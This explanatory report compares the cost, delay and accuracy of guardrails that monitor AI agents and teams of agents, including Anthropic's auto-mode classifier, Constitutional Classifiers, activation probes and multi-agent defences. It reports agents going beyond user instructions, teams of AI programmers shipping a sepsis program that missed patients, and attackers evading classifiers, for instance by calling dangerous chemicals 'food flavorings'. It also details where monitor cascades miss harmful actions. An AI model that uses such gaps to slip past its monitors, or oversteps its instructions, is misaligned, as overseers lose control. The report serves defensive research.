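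| Model | Median time | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (deployed) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |

The deployed model is fast for its size because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The smallest model was faster, but it would have blocked a third to a half of legitimate requests. The Qwen3-VL model missed half as many attacks as the deployed model, but it blocked slightly more legitimate requests and took 55 milliseconds longer, which put it over the latency limit. Uber therefore accepted a higher miss rate partly to avoid a delay that few people would notice in a conversation.

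Pal and colleagues at Uber improved the guardrail by giving it a more detailed description of the agent. They tested it with four invented agents for office work, messaging, banking and travel. With only a general description, the guardrail detected 57.3% of the requests and replies that fell outside the agent's purpose. With a list of permitted purposes, refined once, it detected 93.5%. It blocked about 4% of legitimate messages in both cases. The longer description should add little delay, because it lengthens the model's input but not its output.

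The 95-millisecond median is for a single check, and each exchange needs two, so a typical exchange takes about 0.19 seconds longer. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. More importantly, this guardrail doesn't check tool calls, so the figure leaves them out. If it checked every tool call at the same speed, a task with 4.22 calls would take another 0.4 seconds, far less than StepGuard's 2.53 seconds. But judging a tool call requires the task history and a description of the tools, which makes the input longer, and a one-token answer might be less accurate for such decisions.

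### Why the figures can't be ranked

The next table compares the systems. Added times are averages unless marked otherwise, and the figures for AgentSentinel are calculated from its percentages.

| System | What it checks | Model or hardware | Added time | Added cost or compute | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household-robot guardrails that use a model | Instructions, plans or actions | Various | 0.12–22.81 s per task | | Harm falls from 48% to between 6% and 34% |
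| StepGuard | Every tool call | 4 billion parameters | 2.53 s per task | About 825 tokens written per task | Attacks fall from 25.1% to 1.2% |
| ShieldAgent | Every tool call | 7 billion parameters | 5.25 s per task | About 1,460 tokens written per task | Attacks fall from 25.1% to 18.1% |
| TRIAD | The plan and action at each step | 9 billion parameters, one A100 | 5.10 s per step | One chip beside the agent's two | Attacks fall from 87% to 12% (in the user's request) and from 99% to 6% (in tool results) |
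| AgentBouncer | System calls and network requests | GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 s per task | $0.0036 per task | Attacks fall from 99.4% to 10.6% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | GPT-5.6 Luna | About 214 s per task | About $0.035 per task | Attacks fall from 99.4% to 33.8% |
| Uber's guardrail | The request and the final reply | 30 billion parameters, Uber's own servers | 95 ms per check (median) | | Approves 15% of attacks |

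The shortest time in the table is for a single check and the longest is for a whole programming task, so comparing them doesn't show which guardrail is more efficient. Percentages are also hard to compare because they depend on how fast the agent is. TRIAD's 5.10 seconds are an overhead of 271% because its agent needed only 1.88 seconds per step. The agent that StepGuard screened spent about 7.7 seconds of its own time for every check, so the same delay would be an overhead of 66% there. The effect also appears in measurements from the household tests, where RoboSafe multiplied the task time by 4.45 with GPT-4o as the planner and by 20.4 with DeepSeek.

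Relative overhead depends as much on the agent as on the guardrail. AgentBouncer's 38% cost overhead looks high because the programming agent itself cost less than one cent per task. If the agent's model were ten times as expensive and the arbiter's stayed the same, the overhead would be 3.8%. A guardrail with fewer parameters than the agent can also need as much compute per token. The agent in the StepGuard tests has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so the 4-billion-parameter guardrail does at least as much arithmetic per token as the agent.

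The protection figures come from different attacks, and some attacks are much easier to stop than others. Without a guardrail, 99.4% of the attacks on the programming agent succeeded, compared with only 25.1% of those on AgentDojo. A guardrail can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking nearly everything, as RoboSafe did. A fair comparison would test every guardrail with the same agent, tasks, attacks and hardware, and report completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

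None of these figures measures the delay or compute needed to apply ethical norms. *StepGuard* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to find a program and submit it as coursework in a student's name. The guardrail detected no injected instructions, leaked data or damage to any system, and classified the submission as safe. The researchers conclude that it recognises security harms better than breaches of institutional norms such as academic misconduct. Its 0.6 seconds is therefore the time taken by a security check. A guardrail that also caught the false submission might need more context, a longer analysis or only different training data.

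## How does the cost grow when many language-model agents work together?

A guardrail for one agent inspects one stream of actions. In a team, the agents also write to one another and hand over work, and any of these exchanges can carry a harmful instruction. The number of checks therefore depends on how many agents there are and which of them communicate. If every agent writes to every other, the number of checks grows with the square of the team's size. That is much slower than the exponential growth of a shield, but it can still overload a checker that easily handles one agent. Most of the measurements concern security, though one study also covers safety goals and ethical standards.

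### Counting the checks

An operator can check each action, each message, each handover of work or the behaviour of the whole group. If each of *n* agents takes one action per round, checking every action requires *n* checks per round, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the size of the team.

If every agent writes to every other agent, each of the *n* agents sends *n* − 1 messages per round, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1), or 20 for five agents. If one of the agents acts as coordinator and all messages go through it, each of the others receives one message and sends one, for a total of 2(*n* − 1), or 8 for five agents. The number of handovers is also 2(*n* − 1) when the coordinator delegates work to every other agent, because each piece of work goes out once and comes back once.

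| Agents | Actions, one each | Messages, all to all | Messages through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,450 | 98 |
| 80 | 80 | 6,320 | 158 |

Suppose a checker takes 50 milliseconds per message. With 20 agents, it takes 19 seconds to check a round of all-to-all messages, but only 1.9 seconds if the messages go through a coordinator. Changing the team's structure can save as much time as making the checker ten times faster. But an attacker who takes over the coordinator can reach every other agent.

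If each agent posts one text to a shared channel, the 380 messages contain only 20 different texts, so a content check needs to run only 20 times. A privacy check may still have to run separately for each recipient, because one agent may be allowed to see a customer's address while another is not.

Evaluating the whole group together takes only one check per round, but each check covers more text. If the 380 messages are all different and average 200 tokens, they contain 76,000 tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model that Ruf and Detyniecki tested would need a little over two seconds to read them. The record also grows with every round, unless the checker keeps only a summary.

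### The queue at a shared checker

The messages of one round don't have to wait for each other if the operator has enough hardware to check them all at once. In practice, agents often share a checker, and then they have to queue. The simplest formula from queueing theory gives the average time from the moment a request arrives until its check is finished:

mean response time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

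Suppose the checker can complete 20 checks per second and each agent requests one every two seconds.

| Agents | Requests per second | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100 ms |
| 30 | 15 | 200 ms |
| 36 | 18 | 500 ms |
| 38 | 19 | 1 second |
| 40 | 20 | grows without limit |

Going from 20 to 36 agents increases the load by 80% but makes the mean response time five times as long. Adding a second checker, so that each handles half of the 18 requests per second, reduces the mean response time from 500 to 91 milliseconds.

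The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that the time each check takes follows an exponential distribution, and that the checker handles one request at a time in order of arrival. It gives the long-run average at a constant load.

Agent teams break these assumptions in both directions. An agent waiting for a verdict doesn't request another check, so the queue can't grow without limit, but the team loses throughput. With 60 such agents, the checker still completes only 20 checks per second, so each agent can act only once every three seconds instead of every two.

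However, teams often act in bursts. If a coordinator hands out eight tasks at once, the last one waits about 400 milliseconds even if the checker was idle before. A guardrail model on a graphics chip can also process several requests together, which raises its capacity but makes each check somewhat slower. The formula is therefore best for estimating roughly when delays will become a problem. Operators who want the actual delays have to measure them under a realistic load.

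### Checking a handover

Claude Code's auto mode runs a check when an agent delegates a task to a subagent and another when the subagent returns its results, in addition to checking the subagent's tool calls. The check at delegation can refuse the handover, but the check on return can only attach a warning to the results.

If the classifier ran only inside the subagent, it would miss what the user wanted. It compares tool calls with the user's messages and is not given the agent's explanations. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Suppose a user asks the main agent to tidy up old branches, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete a list of branches on the remote server. Inside the subagent, the classifier would compare the deletions with an explicit order to delete those branches. It can compare that order with the user's vaguer request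 only when the main agent delegates the task.

For the return check, the classifier reads the subagent's full action history. The result is just a warning, so a false alarm doesn't discard finished work that could have taken many minutes. But the warning only helps if the main agent acts on it, and it can't undo anything the subagent has already done.

The number of handover checks is modest. If eight subagents each make ten tool calls that need the classifier, the 16 handover checks add a fifth to the 80 action checks. Their share is larger when the subagents mostly read, because Anthropic lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. A subagent that only searches the project's code may need no action checks, but its handover still needs two checks. The return check probably also takes longer than a check of a single command because it covers a whole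 history, though Anthropic's post doesn't give a time for either.

### Checks that take microseconds

At the other extreme, some checks are so fast that they would barely slow down even a large team. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that reorganises a team of agents while it is running. When an agent is overloaded, for example because it switches between too many kinds of work, the system splits it into two specialised agents and a coordinator. Small pieces of code called rails run around every model call, and one of them searches the text for sensitive data such as passwords and bank details.

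This rail took 241 microseconds on average when it found nothing to remove, compared with 12 microseconds for a call without any rail. The 99th percentile was below half a millisecond. At that average, checking all 6,320 messages in a round among 80 agents would take about 1.5 seconds on one processor, while a checker that takes 50 milliseconds per message would need more than five minutes. The tests used a stand-in for the language model, so the figures exclude a real model's response time. This matters most for another rail, which asks a model to repair failed tool calls. It took 256 microseconds in the test, but a real repair would also include the time the model takes to respond.

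The rail for sensitive data matches patterns. It can recognise a string that looks like an access key, but Sidik and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some phrasings. A message like "the password is the dog's name and the year we moved" would probably get through. Pattern matching also can't determine whether the user approved an action or whether a hiring decision was fair. In a test with passwords and account details planted in the agent's memory, the number of sensitive items exposed per task fell from 2 to 0. But the researchers also used pattern matching to count these exposures, so the count may leave out the same phrasings that the rail misses.

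Splitting an agent can also expose more sensitive data. In research tasks, a split raised the number of sensitive items exposed from 0.5 to 1 per task, because both new agents received a copy. A rule that gives each highly sensitive item to at most one agent brought the number back to 0.5. Another rule limits the new agents to tools that the original agent had, which the software can verify by comparing two lists.

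To find out whether the new team works better, the system needs a check that takes much more computation. It runs the next five tasks with both the old and new teams. Users see only the old team's results and don't wait for the new team, but the number of model calls roughly doubles for those tasks. If the system reorganises once every 30 tasks, this adds about 17% to the total number of calls. In a small test with real programming tools, a split team needed 2.7 seconds per task, so five trial tasks would take as much time as about 56,000 runs of the rail.

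### Finding the agent that misleads the others

An attacker who controls one agent can use it to persuade the rest. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect such agents from the pattern of their messages. After each round, a small text model turns every agent's statements into lists of numbers. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between agents, then estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The system cuts the suspects' outgoing links so they can no longer influence other agents.

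Wang and colleagues trained the detector on teams of eight agents and used it without retraining on teams of 20 to 80. In a team of 65, 51% of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds without the detector, compared with 12% with it. In a team of 80, the detector reduced the share from 23% to 2%. Because it acts at the end of a round, some agents have already been misled by the time it cuts the links.

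*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the token use of several such defences. The paper's own system, INFA-Guard, also uses a graph neural network, but it distinguishes attackers from agents that an attacker has misled. It replaces the attackers with copies of trustworthy agents and uses a language model to rewrite the misled agents' replies. The percentages in the table compare the tokens used by each defence's own models with those used by the models that run the team. The last column comes from tests in which attackers planted false information in some agents' memory and the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

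| Defence | How it works | Tokens read | Tokens written | Agents answering wrongly after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| G-Safeguard | Graph network cuts links | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| INFA-Guard | Graph network, then rewriting | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| AgentSafe | Access rules and identity checks | 36% | 1% | 24% |
| Challenger | Agents question each other | 52% | 8% | 28% |
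| AgentXposed | Interrogates suspicious agents | 65–66% | 206–207% | 25–27% |
| Inspector | A separate agent reviews and corrects messages | 227% | 75% | 26% |

Inspector, a dedicated guardian agent, read more than twice as many tokens as the whole team it guarded. AgentXposed may be even slower, because it wrote twice as much as the team, and writing takes far longer than reading. If its models were as fast as the team's and it took turns with the team, the total writing time would be three times that of the team alone. Inspector and AgentXposed both gave less protection than the two graph-based systems.

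G-Safeguard has a zero in the table because it uses no language model of its own, although its text model and graph network still need some computing. A defence can also change how much the agents read and write. In the same kind of attack, the agents read 35% fewer tokens and wrote 13% fewer with INFA-Guard than with G-Safeguard. If the overheads in the table also applied there, INFA-Guard used fewer tokens in total, even counting its own. The comparison may be different for monetary cost, though, because the defences that use a language model ran on GPT-4o, a larger model than the one that ran the agents.

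If a guardian reads every message once, its overhead may stay at the same percentage as the team grows, because the agents have to read those messages too, but its total cost still rises. When every agent writes to every other agent, going from 10 agents to 20 more than quadruples the number of messages the guardian has to read.

### When every message looks harmless

Detectors that run after each round are too late if an agent has already sent a password to an outsider. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks messages before delivery. A graph neural network simulates how a message would spread through the team, and the software compares its prediction with records of normal conversations. If a message between agents looks abnormal, the software discards it and has the sender rewrite it. Agents must wait for this check, and a false alarm adds a model call.

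The method can, however, avoid a separate run for every message by first simulating all the messages of a round together. If the result looks normal, it lets them through. It looks for the message responsible only when it finds a problem. In teams of eight agents, with three of them under attack, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 35% to 5%.

Shi and colleagues simulate the whole team because of a pilot test with six agents, one of which received a manipulated tool. They represented each agent's state as a list of numbers and measured how far it moved from its normal value. No agent's state changed by more than 3%, but the team's state changed by 52%. Checking the agents one by one could easily have missed the attack. The contrast may be partly due to how they measured it. If the team's state is an average in which the agents' differences largely cancel out,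 a small change in each agent can be a large percentage of what remains.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, gives clearer examples of harm that no single message contains: harmless fragments of text that become harmful in combination, and true reports that together lead a group to a false belief. It also describes a trade-off between local and central monitors. A local monitor may observe one agent and its neighbours in detail but miss an attack that passes through several agents. A central monitor can follow more of the attack's path, but it often has only rough logs, and the operator has to trust it with everyone's data.

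Keeping a central record of agents' actions may add little delay. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, 2026) studied teams whose agents belong to different operators and pass work to one another without a coordinator. The agents produced a cryptographically verified record of every action, which added negligible delay, not counting the computing used by the auditor that analyses the records. The auditor detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible. Leaving out such checks can also increase computing and delay, since a single malicious agent increased the team's token use by up to 7.7 times and its running time by up to 3.2 times.

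Few papers measure how the runtime cost of these defences changes with team size. Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on teams of 20 and 50 agents, but reported attack success for those teams, not token use. Their token table doesn't give a team size. That omission is common, since only 18 of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined reported the exact number of agents. For now, an operator who wants to know the runtime cost of guarding 50 agents has to estimate it from message counts and queueing formulas, or run a test.

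### Why nobody tested the whole program

Teams can also fail without any attacker. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why teams are less aligned and how to prevent this.

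In the main experiment, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

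The main reason seems to be that each programmer handled one part and nobody was responsible for the whole program. Compared with a single agent, the Mythos Preview team was less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that the program missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when it did notice. Averaged over five models, at least one of the nine agents noticed the harm in only 27% of runs.

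Srinivasan and colleagues then made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 79 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 38 with Opus 4.6, 23 with Opus 4.7 and 16 with Sonnet 4.6, but made no difference with Opus 4.1. About three-quarters of the average gain was associated with more testing, noticing and repairing of problems. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but not these behaviours, so the evidence that the behaviours produced the gain is weaker than the evidence that the safety lead did.

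Having more agents check the code didn't work as well. In one version, each programmer had its own reviewer, which increased the team from 9 agents to 17. In others, the programmers reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. All eight parts can pass review even though the assembled program misses most of its patients.

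The safety lead adds work without adding an agent to the team. The programmers had 400 patient records to test with, and their program could call a language model to assess a patient. If it makes one call for each patient, a full test takes 400 calls, and every repair requires another test. The study charts each arrangement's cost as a multiple of the ordinary team's, but its text gives no figure in tokens or dollars. A program that catches more cases also raises spending on treatment, at $4,000 per patient.

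A safety lead alone isn't always enough. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Adding a safety lead raised the average safety score only 1.5 points above the ordinary team's. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 8.5 points. A single agent scored higher than both teams with a safety lead, at 12.4 points above the ordinary team.

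The third task comes closest to ethical evaluation. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or make predatory loans. A language model graded the proposals on eight ethical dimensions. With Opus 4.1, the teams scored lower than a single consultant. An independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single consultant's, and adding a written specification raised it further. An ethics lead is one extra agent regardless of team size, though it has more to read as the team grows. The study doesn't report what this role cost.

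## How can guardrail models be made cheaper, and what is lost?

A team of agents can need thousands of checks per round, so most of them must add very little computation or delay. Developers have four main ways to reduce these. They can run a small check first and a larger one only on what it flags, reuse computation that the agent's own model has already done, shorten the verdict, or run the check while other work continues. Anthropic combined the first two to cut the extra computation for one of its safeguards from 23.7% to about 1%. The usual drawback is more missed violations, weaker performance on unfamiliar inputs, or a verdict that comes too late. The measurements below concern security, harmful text and coding agents that exceed their instructions. Only one, on sexist language, comes close to testing a social norm.

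### A cheap check before an expensive one

In a cascade, every action goes through a cheap check, and only what that check flags goes on to a costlier one. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂, and the first one passes on a share p of the actions, the average cost per action is

expected cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 10, and the first sends 10% of actions to the second. The average is 2 units per action, a fifth of what running the second check every time would use. If the first check sent on half the actions, the average would be 6 units, and above 90% the cascade would use more compute than the second check alone. The average can't fall below the 1 unit the first check uses, so once few actions reach the second check, any further saving has to come from a first check that uses less compute.

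The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. The first answers with a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons in writing before it decides.

Rereading the prompt in the second stage takes little compute because the server keeps the intermediate results from the first. Only the final instruction differs, so the second stage processes that instruction and then writes its reasoning. Anthropic gives no times or prices for either stage, but measurements from another system can illustrate the effect. In a test by Islam and colleagues, a guardrail that answered directly took 0.067 seconds per prompt, and one that wrote out its reasoning took 0.664. With those times and 8.5% of calls flagged, a cascade would have an average wait of 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.664 if every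 call went straight to the reasoning stage. Flagged calls would take slightly longer than that, at 0.73 seconds, because they go through both stages.

Letting file reads, searches and project edits skip the classifier saves still more. Reads and searches use a fixed allow-list of tools that can't change anything, and the user can review edits later through version control. If such rules settle a share *a* of all calls, the average cost falls to (1 − a) × (c₁ + p × c₂). Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any that are known to let the agent run arbitrary code, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier.

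An allow-list suits some norms better than others. A file the agent has read does no damage until the agent sends it somewhere, which requires a check. But if a norm forbids opening colleagues' salary records, the agent violates it as soon as it reads one.

The classifier also uses less compute because its input is shorter. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both made the classifier worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. Without them, though, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it.

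### Why the second stage adds misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The cascade blocks a call only if both stages flag it, so a harmful call gets through if either stage misses it. Of every 1,000 harmful calls like the 52 real cases, the first stage would let 66 through and flag 934. The second stage would then release about 104 of those 934, bringing the total missed to 170. The first 66 never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage couldn't bring the miss rate below 6.6%. In general, such a cascade misses at least as many harmful calls as its worse stage would miss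 alone.

The rule reduces false alarms because both stages have to be wrong to produce one. The first stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, and the second cleared about 810 of those.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

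The first stage alone would miss less but interrupt far more. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent that makes 20 checked calls has an 83% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms alone would reach the session limit after about 235 checked calls with only the first stage, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

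Operators can reduce the added misses by combining the stages differently. The first stage can block the clearest cases itself, or the system can average the two scores so that a very high suspicion score from one stage outweighs a slightly low score from the other. Both methods need a graded score from the first stage, which a probe provides with almost no extra computation.

### Reading the model's own activations

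As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations before they are discarded. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is harmful.

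The probe adds very little computation because it reuses the main model's processing of the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guardrail model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

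Developers need access to a model's activations to train a probe, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have it. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails for encrypted text, describes this need as a major limit on such methods. Each probe is also specific to one model, so a team of agents that runs on three different models would need three probes, and the operator would have to retrain a probe whenever its model changed.

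### From 23.7% extra compute to about 1%

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much combining these methods can save. The classifiers look for attempts to get dangerous information from a model, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

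That version had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and attackers learned to exploit the separation. For instance, they could tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so they then looked for ways to reduce it.

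The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Compute (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
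| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 1/43 as much compute as the exchange classifier. A newer model and more efficient software together account for a factor of 3, the cascade for about 1.8 and the probe for about 8.

The last factor follows from the cascade formula. In the two-stage system, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier every time, and the first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that. With the probe, the first stage used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of exchanges, so the total fell to about 5.5%, one-eighth of the previous figure.

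When the probe sends an exchange to the classifier, the final system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the two don't have to agree. In tests on stored jailbreaks, this combination caught more than either did alone, and more than two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. However, the classifier never checks an exchange that the probe scores as harmless.

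The last step raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published in 2025, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the first generation.

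The evidence that the final system saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would have expected 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck.

Anthropic had tested a related idea between the two generations, reusing the main model's computation for screening. The best such method added only as much work as one extra layer, while using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the system by about 25%.

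### Probes and long inputs

Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, in which ordinary code surrounded the harmful request.

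The table compares several of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a now old language model prompted to do the same job. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that another model turned into stories. The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
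|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 88% | 0% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0% | 44% | 4% | 21.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3% | 1.2% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 21% | 2.0% |

Averaging token scores over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request so much that it is missed. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches the request but also reacts to stray words, which are more numerous in longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging the scores in every run of ten tokens and using the highest average.

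A probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. Agents are likely to face the same problem, because an agent's history grows with every step.

The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash but missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the probe's result when its score clearly marked a prompt as harmless or harmful and sending only doubtful prompts to Flash. This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error overlap, so the evidence better supports similar accuracy than higher accuracy. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. A determined attacker who keeps adapting can still get past both probes and language models, and the tests covered only prompts, not agents' actions.

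### Shorter verdicts

Operators who can't access a model's activations can still shorten its verdicts. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) measured three guardrail models limited to two output tokens. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, each took a median of 22 to 28 milliseconds.

If the operator also wants an explanation, the guardrail can write it after the verdict. Protect, a guardrail made by the company FutureAGI, sends its label first, and the surrounding software allows or blocks the text without waiting for the explanation. For text, the median time was 65 milliseconds to the label and 653 milliseconds to the end of the explanation. The agent waits for only a tenth of the total time, but the amount of computation is the same.

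Avinash and colleagues tested whether a guardrail makes worse decisions when it decides before explaining, by training versions of the same model to answer in different formats. The scores are F1 for detecting violations in text, images and audio, or only text and audio for prompt injection.

| Violation | Label only | Label, then explanation | Reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 83.9 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
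| Sexism | 89.6 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
| Private data | 68.6 | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| Prompt injection | 95.8 | 94.5 | 93.6 |

The version that reasoned first scored lowest of the three in every category. Avinash and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes reasons too much and reaches far-fetched interpretations. The version with an explanation did best only on sexism, where they think that learning to justify a verdict helped the model detect subtle, context-dependent violations. Many ethical norms are also subtle and context-dependent, but the advantage was only about one point, and the researchers were testing their own product, Protect.

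An explanation the model writes after its verdict can't have influenced that verdict. Auditors should bear in mind that it may sound plausible but have little to do with why the model decided as it did.

One compromise is to limit a guardrail model's reasoning to one sentence. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) measured an average of 0.019 seconds per check without reasoning, on eight chips that handled many requests together. Unrestricted reasoning increased that time by 170.7%, and one sentence of reasoning increased it by 34.9%. Longer reasoning brought little further benefit. Some reasoning helped the models apply custom policies, which matters to an operator who writes norms for a particular workplace. The paper recommends models that can work with or without reasoning, so that the operator can switch it on for unfamiliar rules and leave it off otherwise.

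A guardrail may also be able to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu's *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) starts from their guardrail ARBITER, which writes arguments for both sides before it decides. The new version, LR-Guard, replaces the written arguments with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt. The model is trained to produce activations at those positions that resemble ARBITER's activations while it reasons. Because the tokens are part of the input, the model processes them all at once instead of writing them one by one.

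LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER with one prompt at a time, and 10.9 times as fast with 50 at a time. The advantage shrinks because a chip that generates 50 answers together fetches the model's weights once for all of them, which reduces the time per answer. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine tests of harmful-prompt detection, and all the differences were smaller than 1.5 points.

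If someone asks for the reasoning, a second component reconstructs it as text. Islam and colleagues trained this component to reproduce ARBITER's arguments, so its text shows what ARBITER would probably have written but doesn't prove that LR-Guard decided for those reasons.

### Checking while other work continues

An operator can also leave the check as it is and stop making the agent wait for it. Suppose an agent starts a database search that takes 2 seconds, and a 0.6-second check starts at the same moment. The software keeps the results from the agent until the verdict arrives. The added delay is

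added delay = check time − time of the parallel work, or zero if that is negative

Running the check alongside the search adds no delay in this case. If the check took 5 seconds, the agent would wait 3 seconds after the search finished. The amount of computing stays the same, and if the check blocks the action, the work of the search is wasted. The method is safe here because the software can discard the search results.

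Min and colleagues point out that a check of the user's prompt can run alongside the main model, while a check of the response normally has to wait until the model has finished writing. For an agent, checking the user's request can therefore overlap with planning, but checking an action can't begin until the agent has proposed it.

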